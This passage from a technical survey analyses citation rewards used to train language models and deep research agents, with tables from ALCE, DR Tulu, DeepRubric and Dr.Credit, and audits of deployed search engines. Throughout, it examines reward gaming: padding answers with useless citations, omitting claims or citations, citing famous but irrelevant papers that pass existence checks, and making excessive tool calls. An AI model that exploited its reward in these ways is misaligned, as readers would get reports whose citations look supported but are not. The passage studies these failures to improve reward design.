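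Much of the rise in precision follows from ALCE's rule that a citation can count as precise only if the claim it is attached to is supported. An answer with more supported claims has more citations that can count. The human raters applied the same condition. When every claim has exactly one citation, recall and precision are identical, because the citation is precise whenever the claim is supported. Another of Gao and colleagues' systems attaches one passage to each sentence after writing the answer, and its recall and precision are equal on all three datasets (26.7 on ASQA, for example). ChatGPT's recall and precision were also close to each other before the selection, so choosing by recall was nearly the same as choosing by precision.

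The set-up also left little room for padding, because ALCE allows at most three citations per claim and the four answers were ordinary samples from a model with no incentive to pad. The selection ran only once, with one random seed. The result shows that a mild preference for recall can improve both measures when answers have few citations to begin with, but not what a model would do after thousands of training steps, when it could learn to write answers unlike any of those four. Neither Gao and colleagues nor Chuang and colleagues trained a model on citation recall alone, which would be the direct test.

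### A student project that looked for citation stuffing

In *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a 2026 course project at Stanford, Goyal trained an 8-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning and then checked the results for over-citation. The project used one training seed per run and 40 test questions. The model answers medical questions from memory, without searching. Before training, 85.5 percent of its references did not match any real publication.

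The reward concerns existence, not support. A program looks up each reference in two scholarly indexes and counts it as valid if it finds a close enough match. For an answer with N references, the reward is

R = (valid − 2 × invalid) / N − 0.1 × (share of sentences without a citation)

An answer with no references gets −1. Training used GRPO, with four answers per question.

At the best point in training, the share of invented references had fallen to 76.7 percent. The average number of references per answer rose only slightly, from 7.2 to 7.7, and no sentence had four or more citations before or after. Goyal also found no increase in duplicated references or in the same references recurring across questions.

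These checks are useful, but the reward gave the model little reason to stuff its answers with citations. The main term is an average over references, so an extra reference raises it only if it is more likely to be real than those already listed. Adding a second citation to a sentence that already has one does not raise the other term. The absence of stuffing is therefore little evidence of how a model would behave under a reward that increases with extra citations, such as a sum over references without a strong penalty.

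Among answers that earned a positive reward, the average number of references rose from 2.5 before training, far fewer than in the other answers, to 7.5 at the best checkpoint. Goyal takes this as a sign that the model no longer scored well by citing few sources. But these averages come from only three of 160 answers before training (1.9 percent) and four of 160 afterwards (2.5 percent).

Answers without references received a reward of −1, which was meant to discourage them, but the average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best. Leaving out every reference would therefore have scored better than the average answer throughout training. The model did not learn to do this, probably because it rarely or never wrote an answer without references. GRPO can reinforce only behaviour that appears in the sampled answers, so even a clear incentive may have no effect if the model never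 produces the rewarded behaviour.

The model did raise its score in another way, by shifting its citations toward famous publications, which are easier to recall correctly. References to the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 68 to 89 across the test answers. On a question about cannabidiol and liver enzymes, the trained model cited well-known work on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia, whereas the original model had named a study on the subject. Those citations would pass a check that the cited work exists, even though they would not support the answer.

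### Removing parts of a combined reward

Huang and colleagues tested what happens when a reward loses its citation terms or its coverage term. They started with LLaMA-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and first taught it to imitate ChatGPT's cited answers. They then trained it on the three ALCE datasets with their summed reward, which has three parts, each with a weight of 0.2:

- Correctness adds 0.2 for each expected answer that appears in the text and subtracts 0.2 for each one missing. The model receives this amount at the end of the whole answer. It is a coverage term.
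- Citation recall adds or subtracts 0.2 at the end of each sentence.
- Citation precision adds or subtracts 0.2 at the closing bracket of each citation.

The placement is meant to keep a useless citation from being rewarded for a good answer. Huang and colleagues compared it with a version that gave the whole reward at the end. Under reinforcement learning on ASQA, precision rose from 68.0 to 72.4 with the separate rewards and to 70.1 with the single one, while recall was almost the same. The advantage is small, but it appears mainly in precision, as one would expect, because precision depends on individual citations.

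The full method first trains the model on its highest-scoring answers and then applies reinforcement learning. It raised citation recall by 3.0 points and precision by 8.3 on ASQA, and recall by 11.2 and precision by 14.5 on ELI5. Rewarding recall and precision together thus did not make irrelevant citations more common. But an increase in redundant citations would not show in these figures, because the precision term uses ALCE's test, which gives redundant citations full credit.

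To separate the effects of the reward terms, Huang and colleagues used rejection sampling, in which the model learns from its best outputs, without reinforcement learning. At each step, the program generates two possible next sentences for each of eight partial answers and keeps the eight continuations with the highest total reward. It repeats this until the answers are complete, and the best one becomes a training example. They trained a separate model for each dataset and each version of the reward.

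| Dataset and reward | Expected answers covered | Citation recall | Citation precision | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, all three terms | 40.24 | 77.65 | 74.96 | 51.3 |
| ASQA, citation terms only | 39.79 | 79.42 | 75.69 | 55.9 |
| ASQA, correctness only | 41.29 | 49.51 | 67.54 | 56.3 |
| QAMPARI, all three terms | 17.48 | 20.62 | 21.65 | 11.2 |
| QAMPARI, citation terms only | 12.62 | 20.31 | 21.45 | 10.9 |
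| QAMPARI, correctness only | 23.12 | 15.99 | 16.73 | 15.3 |
| ELI5, all three terms | 11.87 | 61.27 | 56.45 | 83.0 |
| ELI5, citation terms only | 11.17 | 62.92 | 58.51 | 84.3 |
| ELI5, correctness only | 13.60 | 41.06 | 43.38 | 88.4 |

Removing the coverage term did little harm on ASQA and ELI5. Answers covered slightly less of the expected content and became a little longer, which is consistent with a summed reward.

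On QAMPARI, coverage fell by more than a quarter, from 17.48 to 12.62. Each item in a QAMPARI answer list counts as a claim and normally has one citation. Under the citation terms alone, a supported item adds 0.4 and an unsupported one subtracts 0.4, so listing an item raises the expected reward only if its chance of support is above 50 percent. If a supported item is also a correct answer, the correctness term adds another 0.4 because the item moves from missing to found, and the threshold drops to 33 percent. Only about a fifth of the listed items were supported, so many of the model's candidates were probably near or below these thresholds.

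Yet the model seems to have become worse at choosing which items to list, rather than simply more cautious. Its lists were almost as long as before, the share of listed items that were correct fell from 20.67 to 17.63 percent, and the citation scores did not improve. Dropping risky items should have made the lists shorter and more accurate.

When the model was trained for correctness alone, its citation recall on ASQA fell from 69.30 after the initial imitation of ChatGPT to 49.51, while its citation precision rose from 62.20 to 67.54. The model most likely stopped citing many of its sentences, which lowers only recall. The reward did not penalise missing citations, and the model could use the space they would have taken for more answers.

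These comparisons show that a coverage term and citation terms preserve different qualities. They don't show the effect of citation recall without citation precision, because Huang and colleagues always removed the two together.

### Irrelevant citations that survived training

Huang and colleagues also read 30 answers from the fully trained model and sorted the citation errors. In 63.16 percent of the errors, the model misread a passage or combined several passages wrongly. In 5.26 percent, it attached the wrong passage number to a correct fact. The other 31.58 percent were "redundant". These percentages fit a total of 19 errors, six of them redundant.

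Huang and colleagues use the word for passages that are irrelevant to the text, not for passages that support a claim other citations already support. In their example, someone asks what spin means in quantum mechanics. The model answers from memory that a particle can have a spin-up or spin-down state, and cites two passages that mention neither.

The reward should have discouraged this, because each useless citation lowers it by 0.2. But if the judge accepts one in four such citations, the habit doesn't lower the reward on average, and reinforcement learning used a smaller and presumably less reliable judge than the evaluation did. The habit may also come from the ChatGPT answers that the model first learned to imitate. The six errors show that a precision term with the same weight as recall did not eliminate irrelevant citations, but they are too few to identify the cause. Without a similar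 count from before training, it is also unclear whether training made irrelevant citations more or less common.

### Lost detail in training for factual accuracy

Research on factual accuracy examines omission more closely. These experiments reward factual precision, which, like citation recall, is measured as a share of the claims the model wrote. The models answer from memory, without citing sources or searching for better evidence, so they can raise the score only by choosing safer claims or making fewer of them. A deep research agent can also repair a claim.

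Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, measured the largest loss. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model using GRPO and varied the weights of three reward terms. Coverage is the share of a checklist of true facts that the answer states correctly. Checklist accuracy is the share stated correctly among only the checklist facts that the answer mentions. Truthfulness is the average score that a separate model gives the answer's claims. All versions also had small rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length.

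Recall in the table measures the number of supported facts against a fixed target of 32 for LongWiki (questions based on Wikipedia articles) and 64 for LongFact (questions that call for several paragraphs). The win rate is the share of LongFact comparisons in which a judge preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Weights: coverage, checklist accuracy, truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | Win rate |
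|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.661 | 0.435 | 0.614 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 0.776 | 94.6% |
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 0.642 | 49.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 0.633 | 36.8% |

When truthfulness was the only factual term in the reward, LongWiki precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724 and recall fell from 0.661 to 0.369. Recall counts at most 32 facts per answer, so the number of supported facts fell from about 21 to about 12. When coverage received a quarter of the weight, recall was 0.681 and the model was still more accurate than before training.

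Under the same truthfulness-only reward, however, recall rose slightly on LongFact and hardly changed on a third set of harder questions. Judges still preferred the original model's answers on both, so a steady count of supported facts did not mean the answers were as good. This kind of reward can lead a model to omit information, but the size of that risk depends heavily on the questions.

Rewarding the number of claims can offset the recall lost when a model is rewarded only for precision. In another comparison, Li and colleagues started with a model already trained on a stronger model's answers and rewarded it with FActScore, Min and colleagues' measure of factual precision. Recall on LongWiki fell from 0.503 to 0.472. When they added a term for the number of claims, recall rose to 0.616 and the LongFact win rate rose from 29.6 to 70.3 percent. LongWiki precision was lower with the added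 term, at 0.568 instead of 0.647.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* warns that rewarding precision alone makes answers shorter and less detailed. In its own reinforcement learning run, however, the average number of supported facts rose from 23.5 to 30.0, while the average number of unsupported facts fell from 22.1 to 10.1.

One reason may be the reward formula, which divides the number of supported facts by the total number of facts plus one to avoid dividing by zero. An answer with a single correct fact therefore scores 0.50, the same as the original model's typical answer, which has about 23 supported facts out of 46. The extra one in the denominator weakly rewards coverage, but only for very short answers. Five correct facts and no errors would score 0.83, more than the trained model's typical 0.73, so the model could still have raised its reward by giving only a handful of safe facts.

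In an earlier stage of the same project, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, kept the one with the highest precision and trained the model to imitate it. Precision rose from 45.0 to 55.9 percent, but the answers did become less detailed, with the number of supported facts dropping from 23.5 to 17.5. Among ordinary samples, the most precise answer tends to be short, because leaving out false statements shortens the text.

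The next stage trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The researchers used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than about 10 percent, because otherwise the model learned to write much shorter answers. The preferred answers were slightly too short, and training exaggerated the difference. Chuang and colleagues had the opposite problem, with preferred citations that were slightly too long, and they also fixed it by evening out the lengths. With answer lengths matched, the number of supported facts recovered to 25.7, but judges preferred the new answers to the original model's in only 37.8 percent of comparisons.

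Rewarding detail directly led the model to fill its answers with true but general statements. When the researchers added a small reward that grew with the number of supported facts, the count rose to 38.3 per answer and precision rose to 74.5 percent, but the win rate fell from 43.5 to 36.9 percent. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 51.8 percent, with 32.8 supported facts per answer. With the relevance reward still in place, making the weight on detail ten times larger raised the count to 44.2 but lowered the win rate to 45.7 percent.

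## Citation rewards in deep research agents

None of the models in those experiments both ran its own searches and wrote a long report. Developers who train agents to do this usually base most of the reward on the quality of the report and only a small part on the citation score. The quality score serves as a coverage term, so an agent that omits information to protect its citation score can lose more reward than it gains.

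DR Tulu, an open agent with 8 billion parameters, has the most fully documented reward of this kind. Shao and colleagues first trained it to imitate about 16,000 research sessions, most of them generated by GPT-5, and then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning. The main reward in this second stage came from rubrics, lists of criteria for one question, such as the facts a good answer should include. A language model wrote the first criteria from search results and added more during training after comparing the agent's latest answers. Three smaller rewards covered citations, the number of searches and the format of the answer.

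### DR Tulu's citation reward

The scoring program splits an answer into claims and notes which retrieved snippets each claim cites. A support judge, GPT-4.1-mini, then scores every claim:

- **Recall with citations:** 1 if the cited snippets, joined together, fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it, and 0 if they don't.
- **Recall without citations:** 1 if the judge decides that the claim needs no citation, and 0 if it needs one.
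- **Precision:** 1 if the joined snippets are relevant to the claim, and 0 if they aren't. A claim without citations gets 1.

The program takes the harmonic mean of recall and precision for each claim and averages the results:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim F1 + 0.4 × share of valid identifiers

The second term is the share of distinct citation identifiers in the answer that match a snippet the agent retrieved. It is 0 if the answer has no citations.

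### What the formula rewards

The judge rates all of a claim's snippets together, so the agent isn't penalized for adding unnecessary ones. Once one snippet supports the claim, the combined text is relevant to it, however many other snippets the agent adds.

Precision barely affects the score. Snippets that even partly support a claim are relevant to it, so if the judge is consistent, precision is 1 whenever recall is 0.5 or 1. When recall is 0, F1 is 0 regardless of precision. A cited claim therefore earns 1 for full support, 0.67 for partial support and 0 for none, which matches citation recall except that partial support earns 0.67 instead of 0.5. An extra snippet can raise a claim's score from 0.67 to 1 if it supplies the missing support, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged.

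The table shows the formula's results for the ten-sentence draft from the worked example, assuming that every sentence needs a citation and every identifier is valid.

| Version | Average claim F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Padding | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Uncite | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Repair | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Deletion | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Padding adds twelve sources, ten of them useless, yet receives the same reward as the careful repair. The reward would be higher, at 0.92, if the added sources partially supported all four unsupported sentences.

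Sentences that need no citation also raise the average. Adding ten transitions or introductory remarks would raise the draft's reward to 0.88, the same as repairing two claims would. An agent might also learn to word a fact so that the judge classifies it as a summary or background remark.

The identifier term mainly rewards the first citation. A report without citations gets none of the term's 0.4, while a single valid citation earns all of it, even if the cited snippet supports nothing. DR Tulu's separate format reward, which has a maximum of 1, gives another 0.3 for having at least one citation. Further valid citations raise the identifier term only when the report also contains invented ones, by increasing the valid share. If one of five identifiers is invented, the valid share is 0.8, and adding five real ones raises it to 0.9.

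Rewarding the mere presence of citations may keep an agent from omitting them. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained search agents to give short answers, with a reward based on overlap with the correct answer. A wrong answer and a missing answer both scored 0, and the agents answered less and less often. Subtracting 0.1 for not answering and 0.1 for not searching stopped this, and raised the average accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model from 39.1 to 42.9 percent. DR Tulu's claim score has the same weakness, since a missing citation and a failed one both score 0.

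The changing rubrics could help prevent padding, because the model that writes them is given the agent's answers and can add criteria that penalise bad habits. One such criterion reduced irrelevant Python code in a small test. But the training program discards any added criterion on which all the sampled answers score the same, so a criterion against padding would survive only while some answers padded more than others.

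### Citation scores before and after training

Shao and colleagues measured citation quality on ScholarQA-CS2, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), who trained a competing agent in *DEEPRUBRIC*, also published scores for two intermediate versions of DR Tulu. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Citation precision | Citation recall | Rubric coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
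| Base model with search tools | 53.7 | 40.3 | 42.8 |
| After imitation training | 65.3 | 51.6 | 81.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,000 | 90.6 | 76.1 | 84.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 1,900 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 89.6 |
| Final model | 90.5 | 71.6 | 92.4 |

Between imitation training and the final model, citation precision rose by 25.2 points and citation recall by 20.0. The benchmark's overall score, which averages these two measures with answer relevance and one other measure, rose from 72.3 to 88.3. The two citation measures account for 11.3 of those 16 points.

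The large gain in precision, measured by a different judge from the one used in training, is good evidence that the agent didn't learn to attach irrelevant snippets to its claims, since that should have lowered precision. The gain doesn't rule out redundant citations, because the benchmark counts any citation that gives at least partial support.

Some early experiments suggest that the citation reward caused much of the improvement. Shao and colleagues trained several versions for 500 steps with fixed rubrics and the citation reward. With one general rubric for all questions, the ScholarQA-CS2 score rose from 73.4 to 80.6, while scores fell on three benchmarks that don't score citations. Rubrics written without searching produced the same pattern, with the ScholarQA-CS2 score rising to 83.2. These runs used only questions about scientific literature, which could also explain the gain on ScholarQA-CS2,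 a scientific benchmark. However, ResearchQA, one of the three benchmarks where scores fell, also consists of scholarly questions.

The reward also worked with a much weaker judge. When Qwen3-8B, the model from which DR Tulu was trained, was both judge and rubric writer, the score after 1,000 steps was 85.3, against 85.8 with the GPT models. Even if coverage and relevance were perfect, citation precision and recall must have averaged at least 70.6 to produce a score of 85.3, up from 58.5 after imitation training.

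The citation reward was active for only 1,300 of the 4,000 steps. Shao and colleagues switched it off after step 650 because it had levelled off and the calls to the judge slowed training dramatically. They switched it back on for the steps from 3,350 to the end because citation performance had dropped.

The intermediate scores fit this account. Between steps 1,000 and 1,900, with the reward off, precision and recall each fell by about two points while coverage rose by almost five. A more comprehensive report probably has more claims that need support, so greater coverage may itself lower recall somewhat. In the final model, precision was back to its earlier level but recall was lower still. Recall may have fallen further by step 3,350 and then partly recovered, but no scores from that step are available to test this. The changes are also small enough for noise to matter, since two evaluations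 of the agent at step 1,000 gave overall scores of 85.8 and 86.7.

### Training with and without the citation reward

Shao and colleagues also compared training with and without the citation reward, starting both runs from the model at step 650 and continuing to step 1,300.

| Benchmark | With citation reward | Without |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 42.7 | 44.7 |
| ResearchQA | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
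| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Shao and colleagues conclude that the rubrics drive the gains in this phase of training, and the scores support that. But the comparison can't show whether the citation reward causes padding, because both models had already trained with it for 650 steps and could both have learned to pad by then. They report 35.8 citations per answer for the final model on ScholarQA-CS2, but give no count for the model before reinforcement learning or for either branch.

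The average is also insensitive to citation quality. Only ScholarQA-CS2 measures it, where it makes up half of the score, or one eighth of the average. If citation precision and recall had both dropped by 8 points, the average would have dropped by one point. Within the ScholarQA-CS2 score, an opposite change in coverage could also offset a change in citation quality.

Rewarding recall alone can lead a model to make too many tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions by calling software tools. When the reward was only recall, the share of the necessary calls that the model made, the model averaged 18.33 calls per question, although the questions needed an average of 3.15. About half the calls were repeats, and in 97 percent of cases the model used up its allowance without answering. Adding precision to the reward cut the average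 to about three calls.

DR Tulu's claim score is also close to recall alone, but DR Tulu is only loosely comparable to the chemistry model. The researchers deliberately gave the chemistry model no imitation training so that nothing would dampen the effects of a bad reward. DR Tulu began with citation habits copied from GPT-5, which probably made extreme padding less likely.

### Citations in a sample report

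One of DR Tulu's published reports explains how a particular variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease. By a count of its citation tags, it has 39 citations to 14 sources. The first twelve citations each introduce a new source, while the other 27 introduce only two. The report cites one page about a form of migraine six times.

The weakest citations come near the end, where the report finds no direct experiments on the variant and proposes four kinds of study. Each proposal has a citation. Here are three of the four:

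- **Measuring calcium currents in cultured cells:** the citation marks a remark that variant catalogues emphasise the need for functional studies. The source is a page titled "Total 90 pathogenic variants reported for Spinocerebellar ataxia type 6". A list of variants is unlikely to make that argument.
- **Growing neurons from stem cells:** the citation marks a remark that links the loss of one copy of CACNA1A to developmental disorders. The source is a database entry titled with the name of another gene, LOC126862864.
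- **Testing the release of chemical signals between neurons:** the source is a page on CACNA1A mutations in migraine. It may well support the attached remark about what the gene does, but that remark is background and not a reason for this particular test.

DR Tulu marks a citation by placing a tag around the supported words. In this report, the tagged words often follow the main statement and restate the source in general terms. For instance, after a sentence on the variant's clinical classification, the tagged words mostly repeat the title of the database page. If the scoring program treats such a restatement as a separate claim, that claim is easy to support and raises the average. The proposals are outside the tags, and the judge may decide that they need no citation.

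The reward would encourage this pattern, but we can't tell from a single report whether the reward produced it. The model might have learned it from the sessions it imitated, and Shao and colleagues chose the report to illustrate how the agent relates sources to each other.

### DeepRubric's reward for six sources

Zhu, Wei and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's citation reward for DeepRubric-8B, which starts from the same base model as DR Tulu. They first collect evidence on a topic, then derive both the training question and its rubric from it. In the total reward, the rubric has a weight of 0.5 and the citation reward 0.2.

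The claim score is the same as DR Tulu's. The published instructions tell the judge to count a claim as fully supported if the snippets support most of its information, and to count the snippets as relevant if they support some of its key points. This is more lenient than the standard Liu and colleagues' raters used, which required support for the whole claim. The program treats the words inside each citation tag as one claim and the text outside as uncited claims, so an agent can tag just the part of a sentence that its source supports.

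The main change is in the other 40 percent of the citation reward:

structure score = valid share × meaningful share × (0.7 + 0.1 × spread + 0.2 × count)

The meaningful share is the proportion of tagged passages that are not trivially short, which discourages attaching citations to fragments. Spread is higher when citations cover the report evenly. Count is the number of distinct valid sources divided by six, capped at 1.

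This term rewards an agent for citing more sources, whether or not they support anything. But the incentive is small, since going from one source to six adds 0.067 to the citation reward and 0.013 to the total. A long report such as the one on CACNA1A would cite more than six sources anyway, so the term matters mostly for reports that cite very few. The first citation adds much more, about 0.10 to the total reward, including a bonus in the format score.

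Over 140 steps of reinforcement learning, citation precision on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 83.9 to 91.5 percent and recall from 61.4 to 72.2 percent. Almost all the gain in recall came in the first 75 steps. As with DR Tulu, the rise in precision is evidence against widespread irrelevant citations. But Zhu, Wei and colleagues did not train a version without the citation reward or report how many citations each version used.

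Human raters compared 30 pairs of reports from DeepRubric-8B and DR Tulu. By majority vote of three raters, DeepRubric-8B had better citations in 11 pairs and worse ones in 7, with 12 ties. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

### Charging for extra sources

*Dr.Credit* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the split of 0.6 for support and 0.4 for valid identifiers but restores a real precision term. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of two values: how well its sources support it together, and the share of them that support it individually. If one source fully supports a claim, adding a useless source lowers that share to 1/2 and the claim's score from 1 to 0.67. Adding three useless sources lowers the score to 0.40. Under DR Tulu's formula, the score would remain at 1 in both cases.

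The stricter test could also penalise useful citations. Suppose a claim cites two pages that each support half of it. If the judge requires each page to support the whole claim, both pages fail and the claim scores 0, whereas it would score 1 if partial support counted.

The formula may also encourage agents to remove citations. It appears to average only over claims that have them, so a factual statement with no citation would not lower the score. Padding the ten-sentence draft would then reduce its score from 0.85 to about 0.81, but removing the two failing citations would raise it to 1.00, the same as repair or deletion. DR Tulu's check for missing citations prevents this, but its formula still rewards padding.

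Dr.Credit also discourages redundancy during the search. Each time the agent opens a page, a judge compares it with the evidence already found and gives credit only for new support. Without this memory of earlier evidence, average scores on three benchmarks fell by 3.0 points. The reward gives the agent less reason to collect pages that repeat the same information, which could leave it with fewer redundant sources to cite. None of the four benchmarks in the evaluation scores citations, so the effect on finished reports is unknown.

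A simpler approach is to cap the number of citations. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) describes an agent that writes peer reviews of scientific papers, with a reward meant to discourage "citation stuffing". The reward penalises a review with more than 3.5 citations per source and typically limits the number of references to between two and five. The second limit matters because an agent could otherwise lower the ratio by citing more sources. The CACNA1A report has 39 citations to 14 sources, a ratio of 2.8, so it would pass the first limit but not the second. Such caps suit a short review better than a long report, where many claims may need different sources.

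### How much weight citations get

The table shows published weights for three agents. It includes O-Researcher (*O-Researcher*, 2026) as an example of an agent whose reward has no separate citation term. Shao and colleagues define each part of DR Tulu's reward but do not give the relative weights in the paper.

| Part of the reward | DeepRubric-8B | Dr.Credit | O-Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report quality | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
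| Citations | 0.20 | 0.15 | None |
| Format | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Searches or tool use | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Report length | None | 0.05 | None |

*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) gives the agent a citation-aware bonus only when its final answer is correct, rather than using fixed weights. This method requires questions with known answers.

With weights this low, even a well-designed citation score gives weak guidance. If Dr.Credit's agent added one useless source to every claim in a fully supported report, its total reward would fall by only 0.03. Small differences in rubric scores could easily hide that loss.

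The low weight on citations helps keep agents from omitting claims. DeepRubric's questions have seven criteria on average, so each criterion is worth about 0.07 of the total reward. Suppose a report has 40 claims, ten of them unsupported. Deleting one unsupported claim raises the total reward by about 0.002 through the claim score, and repairing it raises the total by 0.003. If the deleted claim was needed to meet a criterion, the agent loses about thirty times what it gains.

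This protection covers only information that the rubric requires. About 42 percent of DeepRubric's criteria assess reasoning, which leaves about four per question that require specific facts. These don't cover most claims in a long report, so the agent still gains slightly by deleting any of the remaining claims that it cannot support. That helps the reader when the claim is wrong, but when it is right, the report loses a correct detail and its rubric score does not fall.

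## What audits of deployed systems find

Companies rarely publish the rewards they use to train their research agents, so outsiders can judge the agents only by their answers. Audits since 2023 have found many claims without adequate support and many citations that don't support the claims they are attached to, often in the same product. The audits show less about redundant citations, because most of their measures count any supporting source as good.

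### Four search engines in 2023

Liu and colleagues asked Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat 1,450 questions between late February and late March 2023. The questions included past Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. One of 34 trained raters judged each answer. For 250 answers that three people rated, pairs of raters agreed more than 82 percent of the time.

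| Engine | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) | Perceived utility (1 to 5) | Overlap with source wording (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7 | 72.7 | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 | 4.62 | 28.6 |
| Average | 51.5 | 74.5 | 4.50 | 31.3 |

On average, nearly half the sentences lacked full support, and a quarter of the citations did not support the sentence they were attached to. YouChat often gave no citations. Citation recall averaged 58.5 percent on Google searches that a Wikipedia passage could answer, but 44.3 percent on the essay questions. Liu and colleagues suspect that engines write unsupported statements when their search finds no page that answers the question.

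The failed citations weren't necessarily padding, since these averages count a failed citation the same way whether it is the only one on a sentence or one of four.

The engines with more precise citations seemed less helpful to raters, who scored helpfulness before checking any citations. Across the four engines' averages, the correlation between citation precision and perceived utility was −0.96. Liu and colleagues think copying is the cause, because text taken from a page is nearly always supported by that page but may not answer the question. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat closely paraphrased pages about biological evolution.

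Citation precision was higher for engines whose wording overlapped more with their sources (a correlation of 0.80), but that result depends on Bing Chat. Among the other three engines, Perplexity copied least and had the highest precision. The gap in perceived utility between the best and worst engines was also only 0.28 points. Copying plausibly explains Bing Chat's scores, but four engines are too few to establish a general rule.

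### Dense citation and high scores

In a more recent comparison, Shao and colleagues ran several systems on the 100 computer-science questions in the ScholarQA-CS2 test set. They probably did this in late 2025, since their cost estimates use prices from that November. The table adds two calculations to their figures. The first divides the number of citations by answer length, for which the paper gives no unit. The second uses each system's citation count and precision to estimate how many of its citations fail.

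| System | Citations per answer | Answer length | Citations per 1,000 units of length | Failing citations per 1,000 units | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 61.2 | 2,091 | 29.3 | 2.2 | 92.4 | 81.2 |
| DR Tulu | 35.8 | 1,889 | 18.9 | 1.8 | 90.5 | 71.6 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 6,445 | 12.4 | 2.8 | 77.4 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5 with search | 28.1 | 2,359 | 11.9 | 3.8 | 67.8 | 45.6 |
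| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 8.6 | 1,311 | 6.6 | 2.1 | 68.5 | 29.4 |

OpenAI Deep Research has the most citations per answer, mainly because its answers are about three times as long as most of the others. Ai2 ScholarQA cites more than twice as often relative to length and has the best citation precision and recall. DR Tulu is second on all three measures. A high citation count alone therefore doesn't show that a system adds unnecessary citations.

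The systems differ mostly in how many supporting citations they add, which ranges from about 4 to 27 per 1,000 units of length. The number of failing citations ranges only from about 2 to 4 over the same length. The three commercial systems have low recall, which suggests that they under-cite, although some of their claims may have citations that only partly support them.

More citations don't guarantee better support. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compares systems that write literature surveys. One of them, SurveyForge, had 0.307 citations per sentence and a recall of 0.503, while the paper's own system had 0.287 citations per sentence and a recall of 0.630.

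### What else could explain the scores

Citation scores depend heavily on the search tools a model uses. When Shao and colleagues gave GPT-5 the tools that DR Tulu uses, its citation precision was 42.5 percent and its recall 33.7 percent. With OpenAI's own search, precision was 67.8 percent and recall 45.6 percent.

The systems also give the judge different kinds of evidence. DR Tulu cites short snippets that it retrieved, so the judge reads the same text as the agent. OpenAI Deep Research and GPT-5 give only links, so Shao and colleagues downloaded the pages and used their text. These pages may be long, may have changed, or may be behind a paywall. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* explains that the benchmark gives at most half credit when only a source's title is available. For example, if the judge had only titles for 40 percent of a system's claims, the system's recall could not exceed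 80 percent.

Unreadable pages probably don't explain most of the gap. In a separate audit of web answers, a similar download tool failed on about 15 percent of links. If each claim had one source, that failure rate would lower a system's recall by at most 15 points, but OpenAI Deep Research is 38 points behind Ai2 ScholarQA. Paywalls may be more common among scientific papers, though.

The judge is another source of error. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* compares its verdicts with those of human experts on the same claims. They agreed 69 percent of the time on recall and 75 percent on precision. The judge was usually more lenient, so the true scores may be lower than those in the table. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) helped create both the benchmark and the two systems that scored best on it, so those systems may suit its format particularly well.

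The benchmark doesn't penalize redundant citations, so some of Ai2 ScholarQA's 61 citations per answer could repeat evidence that others supply. The benchmark also averages precision claim by claim, which reduces the penalty for padding an answer with citations.

### Counting only the citations that support something

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports both the number of citations that support their claims and the share that do. Experts in 22 fields wrote the benchmark's 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracts each cited statement with its link and checks whether the linked page supports it. In a sample of 100 statement-link pairs, its labels matched human judgments for 96 percent of the pairs people judged supported and 92 percent of those they judged unsupported.

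The benchmark has two citation measures:

- **Citation accuracy** is the share of a report's statement-link pairs that pass, averaged over tasks. A report without citations scores 0.
- **Effective citations** is the average number of pairs per report that pass.

Du and colleagues collected the agents' reports between April 1 and May 8, 2025, and the answers of ordinary models with search between May 11 and 13. The last column is the number of failing pairs, estimated from the other two columns.

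| System | Citation accuracy (%) | Effective citations | Failing citations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 81.4 | 111.2 | 25 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 78.0 | 40.8 | 12 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 90.2 | 31.3 | 3 |
| Grok Deeper Search | 83.6 | 8.2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 93.7 | 32.5 | 2 |
| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 39.4 | 8.4 | 13 |

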